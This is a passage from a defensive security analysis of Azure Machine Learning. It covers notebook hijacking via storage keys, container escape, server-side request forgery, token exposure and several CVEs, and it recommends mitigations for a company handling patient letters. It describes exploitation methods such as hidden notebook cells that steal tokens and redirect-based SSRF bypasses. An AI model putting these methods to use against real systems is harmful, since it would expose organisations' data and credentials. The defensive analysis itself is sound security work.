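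Microsoft is therefore right that customers should treat storage and compute as one unit, but Orca Security is also right that, under the defaults, a mistake with storage permissions could do far more damage than a customer would expect. Microsoft could have turned SSO off without changing its definition of the boundary.

Azure Machine Learning now runs jobs from a snapshot of a pipeline component's code. Changing the script in storage no longer affects existing or scheduled jobs unless somebody updates or re-registers the component. Orca Security says this essentially fixes the vulnerability.

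Microsoft also promised to turn SSO off by default in a future version of its programming interface. It's unclear whether it has done so. Microsoft's reference for the July 2025 preview version lists an on/off setting for SSO but gives no default, so customers should set it themselves.

### Notebooks and storage keys

Notebooks are exposed in a similar way because the workspace keeps them in a shared folder in the same storage account. *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, from the security testing company NetSPI, shows that someone with access to the folder can add a cell (a block of code or text) to a notebook and hide both its code and its output in the editor. The added code runs the next time the whole notebook is run, either by its owner or on a schedule. If SSO is on, the code can get a token for the person running the notebook, and if the machine has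 a managed identity, it can get a token for that too.

The snapshot change probably doesn't help with notebooks. As Orca Security describes it, the change applies to pipeline components, whereas engineers open their notebooks directly from the shared folder.

A permissions flaw once let users with almost no rights carry out this attack. Azure's Reader role is meant to let someone view a workspace's settings without changing anything. Two researchers, Aled Mehta and Christian Philipov, reported that a Reader could also retrieve the stored passwords and keys for a workspace's data sources. NetSPI then found that the same request returned the key to the storage account that holds the notebooks, so a Reader could alter a colleague's notebook and wait for the colleague to run it. Microsoft corrected the permissions promptly after NetSPI's report, but anyone with write permission on the workspace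 can still retrieve these keys.

An attacker could also find the key on the machines. Surana's 2023 conference talk, *Uncovering Azure's Silent Threats*, explains that a compute instance needs the storage account's key to connect to the shared folder. Surana found the key in readable form in four places on the instance, including two logs. Developers sometimes post error logs on public sites when they ask for help, which could have exposed the key, and a malicious Python package could also have read it. Because everyone in the workspace uses the same folder, a key from one engineer's machine gave access to everyone's notebooks. Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2023-23382 and fixed it.

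Surana found three more weaknesses in 2023:

| Weakness | What an attacker could do | Limit or response |
|---|---|---|
| A Microsoft management program on each compute instance ran as root and answered other machines without a login (CVE-2023-28312) | Read the instance's logs from another machine in the same virtual network, including commands the engineer had run as root | Microsoft fixed it |
| Training jobs ran in privileged containers, which lack most of the usual restrictions | Escape from the container to the virtual machine | The machine served no other customer, but a later job in the same workspace sometimes ran on it |
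| An attacker could stay in a workspace without being noticed | Keep access after the original break-in | Microsoft planned a fix for the end of August 2023 |

Surana and Fiser's *You Can't See Me* describes the hidden access in more detail. The container escape is the most relevant to teams that share a workspace. Surana left a file on the virtual machine, deleted the job and started another, and sometimes the file was still there. A malicious job could have left behind a program that waited for a colleague's job to bring in the patients' letters. Microsoft may have changed this set-up since.

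### Requests into Microsoft's network

The other boundary separates customers from the servers on which Microsoft runs the service. The platform's website lets a user add data by entering a web address, and Microsoft's servers fetch the file. In December 2022, Orca Security found that any logged-in user could make the servers fetch any address and return the contents, a flaw known as server-side request forgery (SSRF).

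Orca Security demonstrated the flaw by fetching its own public website. Microsoft fixed the flaw after 18 days by checking the addresses more carefully. It rated the risk as low because its investigation found that the flaw gave no access to the metadata service, internal services or other customers' data. Orca Security's published test is consistent with that finding.

Sixteen months later, Wiz and Tenable reported more SSRF flaws in the same service, along with a path traversal flaw, which typically lets a user reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use. The new flaws reached further into the service. According to Microsoft's *Mitigating SSRF Vulnerabilities Impacting Azure Machine Learning*, requests to internal addresses could reach the Kubernetes infrastructure behind the service and expose details of its network and pods, which an attacker might have used to disrupt the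 service.

The flaws made it possible to bypass some existing checks. Microsoft's fix, completed on 9 May 2024, added stricter checks on user input and redirects. A redirect is a reply that sends a program to another address. Checking only the first address isn't enough, because a harmless-looking website can pass the check and then redirect the server to an internal machine.

Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws or compromised a customer's resources, and customers didn't have to do anything. It did the investigation itself and published no details of how it searched. It said it was reviewing all traffic between its services and would apply stricter controls inside the network. Weak internal controls had let Wiz take over a whole cluster at SAP. Microsoft mentioned leaked information and possible disruption at Azure, but nothing as serious as a cluster takeover.

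Tenable later reported in *Microsoft Azure AI/ML Studio Information Disclosure* that compute instances could also obtain tokens for a subscription internal to Microsoft. When a program on an instance requests a token through Azure's command-line tool, the platform redirects the request so that the program gets an identity meant for the customer. A direct request to the metadata service bypassed this redirection.

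The attack on Hugging Face also started at the metadata service, but the identity available there gave access to the cluster's secrets. Tenable rated the Azure leak as low severity and had no reason to believe that the tokens gave access to other customers. Microsoft disputed the severity two weeks after the report of 31 October 2024, and by mid-December Tenable agreed with Microsoft's revised findings.

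The low rating is reasonable as long as these identities have no useful permissions. If Microsoft gave one of them more permissions by mistake, any customer's code on such a machine might be able to use those permissions. Microsoft told Tenable it was looking into ways to make the tokens inaccessible.

### Flaws that Microsoft has barely described

On 18 July 2025, Microsoft published three flaws in Azure Machine Learning that it had already fixed. The official record for one of them, MITRE's *Azure Machine Learning Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), attributes CVE-2025-49747 to missing authorisation, meaning the service didn't check whether a user was allowed to perform an action. GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2025-49747* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's advisory. A Microsoft employee found the flaw, nobody had exploited it, and customers didn't need to do anything. The advisory doesn't identify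 the action or the data an attacker could have reached.

The severity scores provide a few clues, but the scorers disagree. For CVE-2025-49746, GCVE (2025) lists 9.9 out of 10 from Microsoft and 8.8 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Both scorers assume that the attacker has an ordinary account and can do severe damage. They differ only on scope, or whether the damage extends beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw, which Microsoft assumes it does.

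That could mean damage to another customer, or it could mean that an attacker got from a workspace into the same customer's other Azure services, as in the experiment with the pipeline scripts. An earlier flaw, CVE-2025-30390 from April 2025, also has a score of 9.9 on stack.watch's list and a similarly brief description. Microsoft hasn't ruled out a leak between customers for its most severe flaws, so the absence of any published leak is weaker evidence than it first appears.

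For CVE-2025-47995, NVD's severity score is the higher one this time. GCVE (2025) lists Microsoft's score as 6.5, which assumes that an attacker could read data but not change it or stop the service. NVD gives 8.8 because it assumes an attacker could do all three. Microsoft knows its own system better, but outsiders can't check which assumption is right.

Two advisories from May 2026 concern notebooks. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning Notebook Spoofing Vulnerability* (2026) covers CVE-2026-32207, a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker's code run in another person's browser as part of a website that person trusts. The attacker doesn't need an account but has to get a user to do something, such as open a page. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when it published the advisory, which gives no technical details.

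Microsoft's *CVE-2026-33833 Azure Machine Learning Notebook Spoofing Vulnerability* (2026) describes how an attacker could put malicious styling instructions in a notebook's text cell. When someone viewed the notebook, the styling could expose sensitive information shown on the platform's website. The advisory marks customer action as required and names version 1.7.6 as the fix, but its only instruction is a link to a feed of software packages. Customers use notebooks through a website that Microsoft runs, so it's unclear what they should install.

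Two listings by a security-research company, STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-49747* (2025) and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-32207* (2026), give lower scores than Microsoft without naming the scorer.

| Flaw | Cause according to Microsoft | Microsoft's score | Other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-47995 | Weak authentication | 6.5 | 8.8 (NVD) |
| CVE-2025-49746 | Improper authorisation | 9.9 | 8.8 (NVD) |
| CVE-2025-49747 | Missing authorisation | 9.9 | 8.8 (STAR Labs, scorer not named) |
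| CVE-2026-32207 | Cross-site scripting | 8.8 | 6.1 (STAR Labs, scorer not named) |
| CVE-2026-33833 | Injected styling in a notebook | 8.2 | |

Microsoft publishes these entries for transparency, even though customers can't install a fix for most of them. That is better than fixing the service silently, but an administrator at the medical company can't tell from one sentence whether the patients' letters were ever at risk, or what to look for in old logs.

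### What customers can and can't control

The most useful precaution is to keep the letters in a separate storage account from the workspace's code. The contractor who removes patients' names can then work on the letters without being able to change a notebook or script. Only people who are allowed to run code in the workspace should have write access to the workspace's storage account.

The company should also turn off SSO and give each compute instance a managed identity with only the permissions its jobs need. It's best to decide this before creating the instance. Trend Micro says that SSO, root access and managed identity are options on the form for a new instance, and that removing root access later requires recreating the instance.

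| Failure | What would have limited it | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Altered scripts and notebooks | Fewer people with write access to storage, SSO off, narrow identities | Colleagues in one workspace can still alter each other's notebooks |
| Storage keys leaked to Readers or through logs | No public access to the storage account | A thief who is already inside the company's network can use the key |
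| Unprotected management program | No unrelated machines in the same virtual network | Other machines in the project can still connect |
| Container escape and reused machines | A separate workspace for each sensitive project | Jobs within one project still share machines |
| Malicious notebooks | Opening only notebooks from known authors | A colleague's account may itself be under an attacker's control |
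| Request forgery and tokens for Microsoft's subscription | No customer setting | Only Microsoft can fix its servers |
| Authorisation flaws of 2025 | Unknown, because Microsoft hasn't described the attacks | Only Microsoft can fix the missing checks |

Orca Security also suggests making important scripts unchangeable, keeping old versions and checking each script's fingerprint against a known one before it runs. These measures suit finished pipelines better than notebooks, which engineers edit often, so monitoring is more practical for notebooks. NetSPI recommends watching for requests to list the storage account's keys, followed by unusual changes to notebook files.

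The managed virtual network's closed modes would have given only limited protection. They could have stopped a malicious notebook from sending a stolen token to an outside server. But in Orca Security's experiment, the script wrote the password to a log in the company's own storage, which the attacker could already read, and changed the attacker's role through Azure's management service, to which the default rules allow connections.

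Some permissions are also outside the customer's control. Microsoft gives the workspace's identity the Contributor role for the workspace's resource group and access to every key and password in the workspace's key vault, and tells customers not to revoke either. The medical company can limit the consequences by using a separate resource group and key vault only for the workspace. Once training is over, it can also remove the private endpoint to the letters and the job's permission to read them, so that no connection to the letters is open if Microsoft's checks fail again.
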